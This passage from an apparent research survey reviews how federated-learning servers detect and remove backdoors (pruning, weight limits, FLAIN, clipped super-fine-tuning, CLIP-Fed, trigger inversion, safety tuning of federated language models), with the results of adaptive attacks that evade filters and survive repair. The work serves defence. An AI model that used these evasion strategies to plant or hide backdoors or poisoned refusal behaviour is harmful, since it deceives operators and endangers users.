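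Fine-tuning improved both accuracy and the attack success rate on MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST it recovered almost four points of accuracy but raised the attack success rate by 4.5 points. The trade-off was poor on CIFAR-10, where accuracy rose by 0.4 points and the attack success rate by about 20. For the attack meant to get trucks classified as deer, pruning had cut the success rate from 85.3% to 3.3%, but after fine-tuning and weight limits it was 49.1%. Wu and colleagues write that limiting the weights brings the attack success rate back down to the level it would have had without fine-tuning, but their CIFAR-10 results contradict this.

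These results are from 2020, when 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 was already modest. It is also not entirely clear which network produced the CIFAR-10 figure. The preprint describes a model with four convolutional and three fully connected layers, while the conference version reports almost identical results for VGG11, a standard network with eight convolutional layers.

### When the backdoor shares its neurons

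Pruning did much less on its own. Wu and colleagues tested 18 pairs of victim and target digits on MNIST. The ranking vote brought the attack success rate below 10% for five pairs, and the majority vote did so for seven. Under each vote, the rate stayed above 97% for all the remaining pairs. For attacks on nines, the rate fell below 1% under either vote when the target was one, but stayed at 99.9% when the target was five.

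Wu and colleagues' pruning curves fit their explanation that the backdoors that survive pruning share neurons with normal behaviour. The server could delete more than 30 of the layer's 50 neurons before clean accuracy or the backdoor's success changed. With further pruning, the backdoor that turned nines into twos failed before clean accuracy did, but for the one that turned nines into zeros, clean accuracy fell first. The server measures only clean accuracy, so in the second case it stops pruning while the backdoor still works. The curves are indirect evidence because they didn't measure how much the two sets of neurons overlapped.

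Pruning doesn't reliably remove backdoors from nine to one. In a separate test on that pair of digits, with triggers of one, three, five, seven and nine pixels, pruning removed only the nine-pixel backdoor. The other four still succeeded at least 96.9% of the time. Which neurons a backdoor uses seems to depend on the trigger, and perhaps on chance during training, so an operator can't predict from the task whether pruning will work.

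Weight limits worked in many of these cases. On Fashion-MNIST, pruning left two of the nine backdoors with success rates of 93.6% and 87.7%, and the limits reduced these to 0.2% and 3.2%. In the test of trigger sizes, a fixed $\Delta$ of 3 reduced the success rates of three of the five backdoors to 1.4% or less but left those of the three-pixel and seven-pixel backdoors at about 34%. Wu and colleagues say that adjusting $\Delta$ for each model would have lowered these rates further.

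Shared neurons also explain why pruning damages the model. If the server prunes a shared neuron, it removes honest behaviour along with the backdoor. Hu and colleagues regard lost accuracy on the main task as the limitation that pruning and adding noise share. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), which removes backdoors by unlearning instead, calls the problem "neuron entanglement".

Pruning has done worse in recent tests than in those of 2020. In *SoK*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) trained backdoored CIFAR-10 models with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round, and gave the server 100 clean images. The server deleted the least active neurons in the last convolutional stage until accuracy had fallen by one point, then fine-tuned on the clean images. The attack success rate was between 75% and 93% before the repair and between 80% and 92% afterwards, and clean accuracy fell by about five points. Fine-tuning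 without pruning lowered accuracy by about as much, so pruning probably caused little of the loss, but it also did practically nothing to remove the backdoor.

Lian and colleagues also compared split triggers with whole ones and found that pruning failed about equally on both. One might expect split triggers to be harder to prune, because models that learned a trigger in pieces often respond to a single piece, which could mean the backdoor is spread over more neurons. After the repair, a single piece still worked about 70% of the time in ResNet-18 models trained on DBA's usual compact layout, compared with 20% in models trained on the whole trigger. The test didn't include the third step, Wu and colleagues' weight limits, so it doesn't show whether that step would still have worked.

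Outside federated learning, *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) gives a similar account of why pruning fails. Its attack keeps the correct labels on the poisoned training examples and never edits the weights directly. The network learns the trigger with neurons that clean inputs already use, so there are no dormant neurons to prune. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested pruning on poisoned language models, with mixed results. As the researchers removed whole components, a backdoor that stopped the model from refusing requests broke down before the model's general abilities did. In another case the backdoor was "at least as distributed as general capability", so there was no separate part to prune.

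### Attackers who expect pruning

An attacker who knows about the repair can interfere with it in several ways, the simplest of which is to lie in the vote. Wu and colleagues report that this made almost no difference when attackers were 10% of the clients. In a further MNIST experiment with ten clients, they increased the number of attackers until pruning stopped finding the backdoor neurons. The full procedure still removed most of the backdoor even when attackers were the majority, because the weight limits don't depend on anything the clients send.

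An attacker can also train the backdoor into neurons that pruning will keep. Wu and colleagues consider this nearly impossible in practice because the attacker would need the final list of deleted neurons. That seems too optimistic, since every client receives the global model and can measure which neurons are active on its own data. An attacker can therefore at least roughly predict which neurons the others will vote to keep. In *Temporal Poisoning*, the backdoor ended up in shared neurons even though the attacker did not try to put it there.

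The attacker's third option is to keep the backdoor's weights small during training, so that the limits don't affect them. Wu and colleagues found that the backdoor then had to use dormant neurons, which pruning removed. Each step therefore makes up for the other's weakness, at least against an attacker who evades only one. Wu and colleagues describe no test of an attacker who uses both busy neurons and small weights, and they give no figures for the attacks they did try.

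### FLAIN: reversing what quiet neurons learned

Pruning sets a neuron's contribution to zero. Ding, Yang and Huang (2025), in *FLAIN*, reverse it instead. Their method works on the first fully connected layer after the convolutional ones. The server keeps a copy of this layer's initial weights from before training. After training, it runs a small set of clean images through the model and records the average size of each input to the layer. Let $w_0$ be the initial weights attached to one input and $\Delta w$ the total change that training made to them. If the average input is at or below a threshold $\lambda$, the server replaces the trained weights $w_0 + \Delta w$ with

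$$w^* = w_0 - \Delta w$$

Suppose training raised a weight from 0.1 to 0.4. Pruning would set it to 0, while FLAIN would reverse the increase of 0.3 and set it to −0.2. On clean images the weight's input might be only 0.01, so either change barely affects the layer's output. On a triggered image the input might be 5. The trained weight then adds 2.0 to a sum that pushes the model towards the attacker's answer, the pruned weight adds nothing, and the reversed weight subtracts 1.0. Unlike pruning, reversal can therefore offset parts of the backdoor that remain elsewhere in the layer.

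The server starts with $\lambda$ just above the smallest average input and raises it in small steps until the drop in accuracy on the clean images reaches a set limit, at most 3.5 points in the experiments. It then rescales the layer's weights to their original overall length. The published algorithm returns the first model that reaches the limit, not the last one below it, so the drop in accuracy can somewhat exceed the limit.

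FLAIN needs no votes or individual updates, so it would work under secure aggregation. But unlike Wu and colleagues' activity measurements, it needs clean reference data. Ding and colleagues used 60 images per class for CIFAR-10 and 20 per class for the other datasets, and more images made little difference.

The FLAIN paper compares its method with plain pruning of the same layer. In the main tests, four of the ten clients were attackers who poisoned 30% of their data. On MNIST and EMNIST, both methods brought attack success close to zero. On CIFAR-10 with similar data across clients, attack success rates for three target classes were 84%, 15% and 65% after pruning, and at most 0.3% after FLAIN. When clients' data differed and the attackers split the trigger, the rates were between 79% and 92% after pruning and a little under 2% after FLAIN, which reduced accuracy by up to five percentage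 points.

The pruning in this comparison had no weight limits, so the results don't show that FLAIN beats Wu and colleagues' full procedure. FLAIN was less effective against lighter poisoning. When attackers poisoned 60% of their CIFAR-10 data, the repaired model had a 1.0% attack success rate and lost 0.9 points of accuracy. When they poisoned only 20%, the attack success rate was 3.1% and the model lost 5.0 points of accuracy.

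Like pruning, FLAIN finds a backdoor only if the trigger acts through inputs that have low activation on clean data. The experiments used fixed trigger patterns that were not designed to avoid such inputs. A neuron that responds strongly to one rare kind of legitimate input can also have a low average activation. Reversing its weights would do more harm than deleting it, since its response would then count against the right answer. FedUP, which uses the weights of known attackers to choose what to prune, relies less on low activation alone.

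### Looking at a few numbers from each client

In *Efficient Backdoor Defense for Federated Learning with Partial Model Inspection*, Wilkerson, Lama and colleagues filter client updates by checking only the biases of the final layer for signs of an attack. Each of these biases is a constant that the network adds to the score for one class, so a ten-class model has ten of them, whereas one of the models tested had more than half a million weights. Like pruning, the method assumes that a backdoor shows up in a particular part of the network, but it can't remove a backdoor that the global model already has.

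For each client, the server computes the minimum, maximum, standard deviation and skewness of these ten bias changes and compares them with percentiles over all clients in the round. An attacker who trains the model to favour one class tends to shift that class's bias unusually far. To pass, a client's minimum must lie above the 75th percentile of all the minimums, which excludes about three quarters of the clients whether or not anyone is attacking.

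On CIFAR-10, with 10% attackers and similar data across clients, the filter cut attack success from 91.0% to 8.3% but also lowered accuracy from 79.5% to 73.7%. Discarding so many honest updates may account for much of the lost accuracy. In the same test, a defence called Lockdown, which prunes parameters that too few clients agree on, left attack success at 69.5%, compared with 6.3% on a larger network.

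On handwriting data that varied across 3,383 people, the filter worked when 10% of clients were attackers, but at 30% it let through a backdoor with a 98.7% success rate. Wilkerson and colleagues then combined the filter with RLR, an aggregation rule that reverses the change to a weight when too few clients agree on its direction. (Ding and colleagues got the idea for FLAIN from RLR.) At 30% attackers, RLR alone failed too. The attack success rate was 99.9%, but the combination reduced it to 1.5%, with 93.2% accuracy. For this, the server has to see each client's ten final-layer biases. These reveal far less than a full update, but standard secure aggregation would still hide them.

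## Fine-tuning on trusted data and the attacks it can undo

Unlike pruning and weight limits, fine-tuning does not involve searching for the part of the network that contains the backdoor. The server trains the merged model a little longer on a small, trusted set of clean reference data. The aim is for the model to keep what it needs for those examples and lose the rest. Attackers cannot take part in this step because it runs on the server, whereas Wu and colleagues' fine-tuning ran on the clients.

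### Why clean examples don't simply erase a backdoor

A backdoored model already classifies clean examples correctly, so its loss on them is low, the gradient is small, and gentle fine-tuning barely changes the weights. None of the clean examples pairs the trigger with the correct label, so training on them doesn't directly counteract the backdoor. Fine-tuning has the same difficulty along the flat directions that FL-WBC targets, where the loss barely changes.

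Fine-tuning on trusted data weakens some backdoor triggers more easily than others. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) reports that further training on benign data gradually suppresses its backdoor in a language model, and attributes this to a trigger that depends on meaning instead of a rare word. Ordinary text keeps changing the parts of the network that process meaning, but it hardly changes the embedding of a rare word that doesn't appear in it.

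Fine-tuning therefore has to disturb the model's weights as well as correct its behaviour. If the server changes the weights a lot, training on clean examples restores ordinary behaviour but not the backdoor, because the examples show only ordinary behaviour. The learning rate, which scales the gradient to set the size of each step, controls how much the weights change.

### Super-fine-tuning and its clipped version

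In *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, Sha, He and colleagues (2022) developed super-fine-tuning, a learning-rate schedule for removing backdoors from models trained in one place. They found that high learning rates make a model forget triggers while low ones preserve its accuracy, so their schedule alternates between the two. The rate rises linearly from a base value to a high peak over several training steps, then drops back to the base and repeats the cycle. After about ten epochs (passes through the data), the peak becomes lower, and the cycle continues for the remaining epochs.

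In one CIFAR-10 test, 100 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning reduced a backdoor's success rate from 94.5% to 22.1%. Super-fine-tuning reduced it to 9.6% in three epochs and left the model with 93.6% accuracy. But the repair was easy to reverse. In another test, two epochs of poisoned training brought the backdoor's success rate back to 93.5%, while a model that had never had the backdoor needed seven. This is a weakness in federated learning, where attackers may keep sending updates after a repair.

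Fenaux and colleagues tried the same schedule on federated models and found that it often destroyed them. The high learning rates of the first phase made the gradients explode, with oversized steps producing ever larger gradients until the weights were useless. They suggest that the method may be very sensitive to its settings, or that federated training may produce a differently shaped loss, but they don't establish which is right. The amount of data may matter too. When Sha and colleagues repaired a model that was otherwise ready for use, they had a clean version of its whole training set, which a federated server never has.

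The remedy was gradient clipping, which limits the length of the gradient $g$ at every training step. In its usual form, with a limit $c$ and a learning rate $\eta$, the step becomes

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\, g\,\min\left(1,\ \frac{c}{\|g\|}\right)$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, a gradient of length 50 would move the weights by 5. Limiting the gradient's length to 1 reduces the move to 0.1 in the same direction. The server can then use the high learning rates without any single step ruining the model. Fenaux and colleagues call this method clipped super-fine-tuning. The best limit depended mainly on the number of reference examples, which helps an operator who doesn't have the attacker's trigger and so can't use it to tune the limit.

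In one experiment, fine-tuning for 100 epochs on 2,000 trusted images, 4% of CIFAR-10's training data, removed an ordinary fixed-pattern backdoor from a ResNet-18, a common image classifier. One of the 20 clients, each of which held about 2,400 images, had inserted the backdoor.

### How far corrupt updates lie from honest ones

To explain which backdoors fine-tuning can remove, Fenaux and colleagues measure how far the corrupt updates lie from the honest ones. For $N$ clients, $R$ of them malicious, they define the deviation as

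$$\delta = \left\|\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{N-R}\sum_{\text{honest } i} T(w_t, d_i)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{R}\sum_{\text{malicious } i} T(w_t, d_i \cup b_i)\Big]\ \right\|$$

$T(w_t, d)$ is the update from training the global model on the data $d$. Client $i$'s clean data is $d_i$, its backdoored examples are $b_i$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value. If the honest clients' average update on two weights is (0.1, 0.2) and the attackers' average is (0.4, 0.6), the difference is (0.3, 0.4) and the deviation is 0.5.

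Filters work better the further a corrupt update deviates from the honest ones, because honest clients are the majority and a distant update looks like an outlier. Rules that cap each update's influence also work better against large deviations, since deviating beyond the cap gives the attacker no more influence. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that every such defence has some deviation threshold $\delta_1$ above which it stops all backdoors. But a filter has to accept some updates for the model to learn, so a corrupt update that is close enough to the honest ones will pass.

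Repair works better when the backdoor has caused a smaller deviation in the model's weights. Fine-tuning moves the weights towards those of a model trained only on clean data. A larger deviation takes more steps to undo, and each step risks losing more of what the model learned from honest clients. So there should be a threshold $\delta_2$ on the deviation below which repair removes every backdoor.

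Suppose a filter stops every update with a deviation above 5, and a repair removes every backdoor with a deviation below 3. An attacker will then aim for a deviation between 3 and 5, which neither defence covers. If the repair worked up to 6 instead, there would be no gap. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pair of defences leaves no gap.

They argue for the two thresholds informally and give no formula for either. Their experiments test the thresholds only indirectly, by measuring attack success and accuracy. The definition describes attackers who only train on poisoned data, but those in the experiments also alter their updates.

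The same deviation $\delta$ can be easy or hard to undo, depending on how many clients are corrupt, how many rounds the attack lasts, and the direction of the corruption. If $R$ of $N$ equally weighted clients are corrupt, their updates shift the average by $\delta R/N$ per round. At a deviation of 1, one attacker among 20 clients shifts the model by 0.05 and eight shift it by 0.4, and these shifts can add up over many rounds. FL-WBC found in its experiments that corruption lay in directions where honest training barely changes the model. A small deviation in such a direction might survive fine-tuning better than a large one elsewhere.

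In tests by Dao and colleagues, an optimised trigger worked up to 60% of the time on an unpoisoned model, which is even harder to fit into the theory. Its deviation was zero, so it should have been the easiest case to repair, but the model had no corruption to remove.

### One attacker against fine-tuning alone

Fenaux and colleagues tested defences against an attacker that knows the aggregation rule and all its settings, and sees every honest update before sending its own. A real attacker would probably know much less, but the researchers borrow from cryptography the reasoning that a defence that holds against this attacker should also hold against weaker ones.

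The attack aims to survive fine-tuning by embedding the backdoor so strongly that any change large enough to remove it would also ruin the model's ordinary accuracy. With one malicious client among 20, the backdoor still worked 87.47% of the time after clipped super-fine-tuning, and clean accuracy was 79.01%. Without any defence, the attack success rate was 99.62% and clean accuracy was 83.02%. The repair therefore reduced attack success by about 12 percentage points and accuracy by about four. With eight malicious clients, the attack success rate after fine-tuning was 98.70%.

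Filters alone also failed, because the attacker could keep its updates just within the limits the filters accept. Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, failed against one attacker, and FLAME failed against two. Multi-Metrics, which compares models by three distance measures and keeps the 30% that stand out least, failed against four. The paper describes attacks on 13 defences but tests only seven of them, so its claim that existing defences are easy to break is partly an extrapolation.

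### Fine-tuning behind a filter

The same researchers then applied clipped super-fine-tuning after each of six filters or robust aggregation rules. Median-of-means randomly splits the updates into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. The repeated version does this ten times and averages the results.

| Defence before fine-tuning | Attackers needed to break it alone | Attackers needed to break the combination | Attack success after fine-tuning | Clean accuracy after fine-tuning |
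|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | more than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum | 1 | more than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | more than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |
| Limit on update length | 1 | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Median-of-means | 2 | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |
| Repeated median-of-means | 2 | 2 | 94.3% | 81.2% |

Three combinations withstood eight attackers out of 20, the most the experiments allowed. The three rules that only limit each update's influence did not, although the theory puts them in the same class as filters. The theory doesn't predict which combinations will withstand an attack, so an operator would have to test them.

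Fenaux and colleagues count a defence as broken only when the attack success rate reaches 50%, so "held" also overstates how well these defences worked. A backdoor that works 35.5% of the time is still useful to most attackers. Little of that 35.5% can be ordinary error, because when the same three combinations faced four published attacks that don't adapt to the defence, the success rate was about 3% to 4% in all but one case. (The exception was model replacement against Krum with fine-tuning, at 21.7%.) On MNIST, the combination with Multi-Metrics had 97.6% clean accuracy but still had a backdoor, with a 37.1% attack success rate.

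The paper describes the loss of accuracy as minimal. With eight attackers, accuracy was 84.6% for an undefended model, 80.1% with FLAME alone, and 74.9% with FLAME and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also lowered Krum's accuracy by about four points. Multi-Metrics gained one point but left the strongest backdoor of the three. When clients' data differed, accuracy ranged from 70.1% to 74.3%, and attack success from 12.6% to 37.9%.

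Fenaux and colleagues argue that the best attack on the filter is also the best attack on the filter plus fine-tuning, since in both cases the attacker wants the largest deviation that gets through. This follows only if deviation is all that matters. Two updates equally far from the honest ones might differ in how well they survive fine-tuning, and an attacker who took that into account might do better. The measurements support the conjecture on two image datasets, but Fenaux and colleagues didn't design an attack specifically to survive both the filter and fine-tuning, which would be the most likely to refute it.

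Protection and accuracy both improved quickly as the reference set grew, then levelled off at about 4% of the training data. Fenaux and colleagues recommend stopping at the epoch with the highest clean accuracy. They checked this rule with three filters and four numbers of attackers, and in all 12 cases attack success at the chosen epoch was below 50%. This is less evidence for the rule than it seems, because another epoch may have left a much weaker backdoor with almost the same accuracy.

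All these tests used 20 clients and small image classifiers. Fenaux and colleagues leave text and audio to future work, and they didn't test triggers that attackers optimise against the current model, such as A3FL and IBA. FLAME, Krum and Multi-Metrics need to see individual updates, so a server that combines any of them with fine-tuning can't use standard secure aggregation. A limit on update length can work under cryptographic protocols, but combining it with fine-tuning failed against four attackers.

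### Where the trusted data come from

Dao and colleagues object that a server with clean data contradicts the privacy premise of federated learning, so BackFed gives its server none. Its comparisons under equal conditions therefore leave out repairs that need such data. Almost everything known about how well these repairs work comes from the people who proposed them.

Fenaux and colleagues accept part of the objection. They limit the reference set to between 1% and 4% of the training data because a server with much more could train a good model without the clients.

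Getting enough trusted data is probably easier than getting data that matches the clients'. Their theory assumes that the trusted examples come from the same distribution as the clients' data, and their reference images come from the same dataset. Public images or one trusted client's records may differ from the other clients' data. If the trusted client is a hospital with no scans of a certain disease, fine-tuning could make the model lose its ability to recognise that disease, much as FL-WBC's noise could, and a test on the same hospital's data wouldn't reveal this.

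### A pretrained model as the reference

A server without suitable data could use knowledge from a model that the attackers have not tampered with. *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks* (Gai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP, a public model trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP turns an image or text into a list of numbers, and the list for a photograph of a frog is close to the list for the word "frog". CLIP can therefore classify images without training on the task.

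CLIP-Fed first uses a generative model to produce labelled images from prompts such as "a frog partially obscured by leaves". The server then adds noise to some of them to imitate triggers. To choose the frequency band for the noise, it puts a visible patch on a clean image, splits the patched and original versions into bands, from broad shapes to fine detail, and finds the band in which they differ most. The server needs no client images for this, but it does need the statistics of the task's real data, because it rescales the generated images to match them.

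In every round, CLIP-Fed first groups the client models by similarity and discards those outside the majority group. It averages the rest and then repairs the merged model in two steps. The first corrects the model's features, the internal description of an image from which its last layer picks a class. If $v$ is the description of an image of class $c$, and $e_k$ stands for a typical description of class $k$, the training loss has the form

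$$-\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(v, e_c)/s)}{\sum_{k \neq c} \exp(\text{sim}(v, e_k)/s)}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity, which compares directions, and $s$ is a constant. Take ten classes and $s = 0.5$. An image with a similarity of 0.9 to its own class and 0.1 to each of the others has a loss of about 0.6. If a trigger-like pattern drags the image towards another class, so that the similarities become 0.3 and 0.8, the loss rises to about 2.1 and training pulls the image back. CLIP-Fed adds up two versions of this loss. One takes the right class's description from CLIP's reading of the image, and the other from its reading of the class name.

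The second step trains the merged model to give the generated images their correct labels and to match the probabilities that CLIP assigns to each class:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE}(y, p_{\text{global}}) + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{CLIP}}\,\|\,p_{\text{global}})$$

CE is the ordinary classification loss for the label $y$, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from CLIP's, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two.

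Gai and colleagues simulated 100 clients with differing data. On CIFAR-10, a fixed-pattern backdoor succeeded 96.1% of the time without a defence and 2.8% with CLIP-Fed, while clean accuracy rose from 78.9% to 81.5%. On a version of CIFAR-10 with very uneven class sizes and 40% malicious clients, the attack succeeded 4.9% of the time with CLIP-Fed and 10.6% with FLAME. In several other tests, CLIP-Fed lowered accuracy by one to three points.

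It's hard to tell how much of this comes from repair, because the CLIP-Fed paper reports no results for the filter alone or the repair alone. FLAME, which filters in a similar way, reduced the fixed-pattern backdoor to 3.6%, although its accuracy was only 70.8%. In a separate run, CLIP-Fed left 2.6% with both repair steps, 6.3% without the feature correction and 7.4% without the second step. CLIP-Fed's "adaptive" attackers vary the trigger size and the share of poisoned data but don't try to work around CLIP, so these figures aren't comparable with those from Fenaux and colleagues' much harsher test.

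CLIP also suits this benchmark unusually well because CIFAR-10 consists of aeroplanes, frogs, trucks and other things that people often photograph and caption. The rise in clean accuracy suggests that CLIP improved the global model's classification as well as removing the effects of the attack. If CLIP already performs well on a server's task, there is less need for federated learning, and CLIP would probably help less with rare diseases or factory sensor data.

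### Safety tuning of language models

A language model can write its own reference data, which partly answers the objection. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) studies malicious clients that train on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, so that the global model will comply with harmful requests. The attack is targeted poisoning without a trigger, since the finished model becomes less safe for everyone who uses it.

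In one defense, the server fine-tunes the merged model after the last round, for 500 steps on 1,000 examples. Some examples pair a harmful request with a safe answer, and others pair an ordinary request with a helpful one, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. The examples can come from an existing dataset, a separate language model or the merged model itself. When a model generates them, it first writes both kinds of request, then answers the ordinary ones directly and the harmful ones with an added reminder that they are dangerous.

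The main tests used Llama2-7B and ten clients, three of them malicious. The honest clients trained on real chatbot conversations from either LMSYS-Chat or WildChat, and the malicious clients trained on unsafe answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset. The safety figures below are the share of answers to harmful requests that an automatic judge classified as safe. Helpfulness is scored out of ten.

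| Model | Safe answers, LMSYS-Chat | Helpfulness, LMSYS-Chat | Safe answers, WildChat | Helpfulness, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 66.2% | 4.19 | 43.3% | 4.75 |
| Attack, no repair | 26.0% | 4.14 | 12.3% | 4.54 |
| Repair with existing data | 44.2% | 4.11 | 17.5% | 4.85 |
| Repair with another model's data | 84.2% | 4.23 | 82.1% | 4.33 |
| Repair with the merged model's own data | 72.9% | 3.73 | 57.7% | 4.39 |

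None of the six filters and robust aggregation rules tested raised the share of safe answers by more than two percentage points on its own. Applying them before the repair also made little difference. With data from another model, the final share was between 82% and 88% with these rules and 84% with plain averaging. These results are consistent with Fenaux and colleagues' case for combining defences, because the attackers here did nothing to make their attacks survive the repair.

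Fine-tuning on data from another model made the attacked model safer than one that had never been attacked. The same tuning also raised the share of safe answers from 43.3% to 74.6% in a federation with no attackers. Ye and colleagues see this as a bonus, and for an operator it is, but it means the safety score doesn't measure whether the attackers' influence was removed. The tuning adds safety training that the honest clients' data lacked, so the score can rise even though the attackers' influence may remain.

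This repair is also easier than fine-tuning an image classifier against an unknown trigger, because the server knows what kind of request the attackers exploit and can show the model such requests with the right answers. *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2024) shows how much these examples matter. Malicious clients took part in the early rounds and raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded to as much as 65%. Several rounds of honest training on medical questions then changed that share very little. In the last few rounds, three clients trained on safety conversations instead, and the share quickly fell below 10%.

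The safety rounds in that experiment harmed the model's other abilities more than Ye and colleagues' helpfulness scores would suggest. One model, LLaMA-3.2-3B, lost up to 3% of its accuracy on medical questions and 20% on mathematics. Ye and colleagues found no such loss in a programming test, where the pass rate was 17.1% without an attack, 14.6% after one and 17.7% after repair with another model's data. The results may differ because Ye and colleagues' repair data included ordinary requests, while Li and colleagues drew their alignment data from a dataset about harmlessness. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) also warns that safety training on the server with only safety data may make the model forget other things, because the server doesn't have the clients' data.

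Later work has moved back towards filtering. Ye and colleagues thought corrupt updates could not be told apart from honest ones because both teach the model to answer directly and in detail. Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, found that a simple linear classifier could separate the two using only changes in the model's first layer. On Llama3.1-8B with 30% malicious clients, the attack reduced the share of safe answers from 75.8% to 14.8%, and their best filter brought it back to 77.1%.

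The two findings are compatible. The earlier defences compared updates with one another, while Tao and colleagues trained their classifier beforehand on labelled examples of honest and malicious updates. They generated these examples from the same datasets that the simulated clients used, though with different samples, so the classifier was trained on updates similar to those it later had to check. The classifier also needs all clients to start from the same random initial values, and it transfers poorly between models. The best version requires each client to train a second set of weights just for the check, which a malicious client has no reason to do honestly. Tao and colleagues don't compare their filter with Ye and colleagues' repair.

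*FedDetox* (2026) cleans the data on clients' devices before training. It is meant for clients who have toxic text without knowing it. Deliberate attackers can skip the cleaning, so it doesn't replace repairing the global model after an attack.

Safety tuning only pushes a model toward more refusals. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* describes malicious clients who train a federated model to refuse requests about a chosen topic. Fine-tuning the model on more examples of refusal would do little to undo this, and a safety test that counts refusals as safe wouldn't detect it.

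Triggered backdoors are another gap, because Ye and colleagues and Li and colleagues repaired models after attacks that had no trigger. A model that refuses every harmful request until a certain phrase appears would pass their safety tests, and a server that doesn't know the phrase can't write training examples that contain it. In October 2026, *FedGraph* still described the effect of triggered backdoors on federated fine-tuning of language models as underexplored.

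## Reconstructing the trigger and training it away

Training examples that contained the trigger would overcome the main weakness of fine-tuning, because the model could learn the right answers to the inputs it gets wrong. The server doesn't have the trigger, but a backdoored model responds strongly to it, so searching over possible changes to the input may find something close to it.

### Searching for the smallest change

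Trigger inversion is a search for a small change that makes a model give the same answer to many different inputs. Wang, Yao and colleagues developed it in *Neural Cleanse* (2019) for centrally trained networks. They describe a backdoor as a shortcut. Making a model label frogs, ships and horses as "cat" normally takes large changes to the images, but if a white square in the corner triggers "cat", changing a few pixels is enough.

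The search adjusts a mask $m$, which sets how much of each pixel to replace, and a pattern $\Delta$, which holds the replacement colours. Together they turn an image $x$ into

$$x' = (1 - m)\cdot x + m \cdot \Delta$$

A pixel with brightness 0.2 stays at 0.2 where the mask is 0. If the pattern's value there is 0.9, the pixel becomes 0.55 at a mask value of 0.5 and 0.9 at a mask value of 1. For each class $t$, gradient descent changes $m$ and $\Delta$ while the model $f$ stays fixed, in order to minimise

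$$\mathcal{L}(f(x'), t) + \alpha \|m\|_1$$

The first term is small when the model predicts $t$, and the second penalises large masks. After one search per class, the operator compares the masks. If nine masks cover 60 to 100 pixels and the tenth covers five, the tenth class is probably the attacker's target, and its mask and pattern approximate the trigger. The operator can then stamp this reconstructed trigger on clean images, keep the correct labels and fine-tune the model on the result. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes this step as unlearning the trigger.

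The reconstructed trigger can be smaller than the real one or look different. Training it away may also leave other triggers that can activate the same backdoor. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) found this in centrally trained models.

Inversion can also find patterns that nobody planted. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a CIFAR-10 "trigger" for the class "airplane" that looked like an actual aeroplane, and reconstructed triggers that worked almost perfectly for classes nobody had poisoned. The search can also get stuck and miss a real patch. Its running time grows with the number of classes. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that the search took 5.2 hours for a face-recognition model with 1,286 classes.

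### SCRUB-FL: learning the trigger from clients' data

Inversion needs clean, labelled images, which a federated server usually lacks. In *SCRUB-FL*, Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026) look for the trigger in the attackers' training data instead. Every client checks its data for suspicious images and trains a small generator to produce more like them. The server receives the generators but not the images.

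The client runs two tests on each class after its ordinary training in a round. Both use features, the numbers that an intermediate layer of the classifier computes for each image. Poisoned images share a trigger, so their features should shift in a common direction. The spectral signature test finds the direction $v$ along which the class varies most and gives image $j$ the score

$$s_j = (h_j - \bar h)^\top v$$

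where $h_j$ is the image's feature vector and $\bar h$ the class average. It flags images whose scores are more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average. The other test, activation clustering, splits the class into two groups with similar features and flags the smaller group. The client keeps every image that either test flags.

The client then trains a generative adversarial network on these images. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator learns to tell them from the real ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator can't tell apart from real ones. The client discards the discriminator and sends the generator's weights along with its update. The server takes an unweighted average of the generators and stores it until training ends. SCRUB-FL needs only the averages of the models and generators, so it could in principle run under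 secure aggregation.

After training, the server uses the averaged generator to make 1,000 images, $X_g$, and fine-tunes the global model on them and on 500 clean reference images, $X_{\text{ref}}$, for ten epochs. With $C$ classes and $f_c(x)$ as the model's probability for class $c$, the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = -\frac{1}{|X_g|}\sum_{x \in X_g}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{C}\log f_c(x), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{preserve}} = -\frac{1}{|X_{\text{ref}}|}\sum_{(x,y) \in X_{\text{ref}}}\log f_y(x)$$

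and the server minimises $3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{preserve}}$. The forgetting loss is lowest when the model gives every class the same probability. With ten classes, suppose a generated image gets a probability of 0.91 for the attacker's class and 0.01 for each of the others. Its forgetting loss is about 4.15. If training flattens all ten probabilities to 0.1, the loss falls to 2.30, the minimum. Meanwhile a clean image with a probability of 0.9 for its correct class has a preservation loss of only 0.11, which rises if the flattening spreads to clean images.

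The server uses a uniform target because it doesn't know the correct label of a generated image. Training on this target teaches the model not to favor the attacker's label, but doesn't teach it the correct one. If the repair worked exactly as intended, a model that classifies 43 kinds of traffic sign would assign each kind a probability of 1/43 when shown a stop sign with the attacker's sticker on it. Wehbi and colleagues report how often the model still gives triggered images the attacker's label, but not how often it gives them the correct one.

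### Results on photographs and traffic signs

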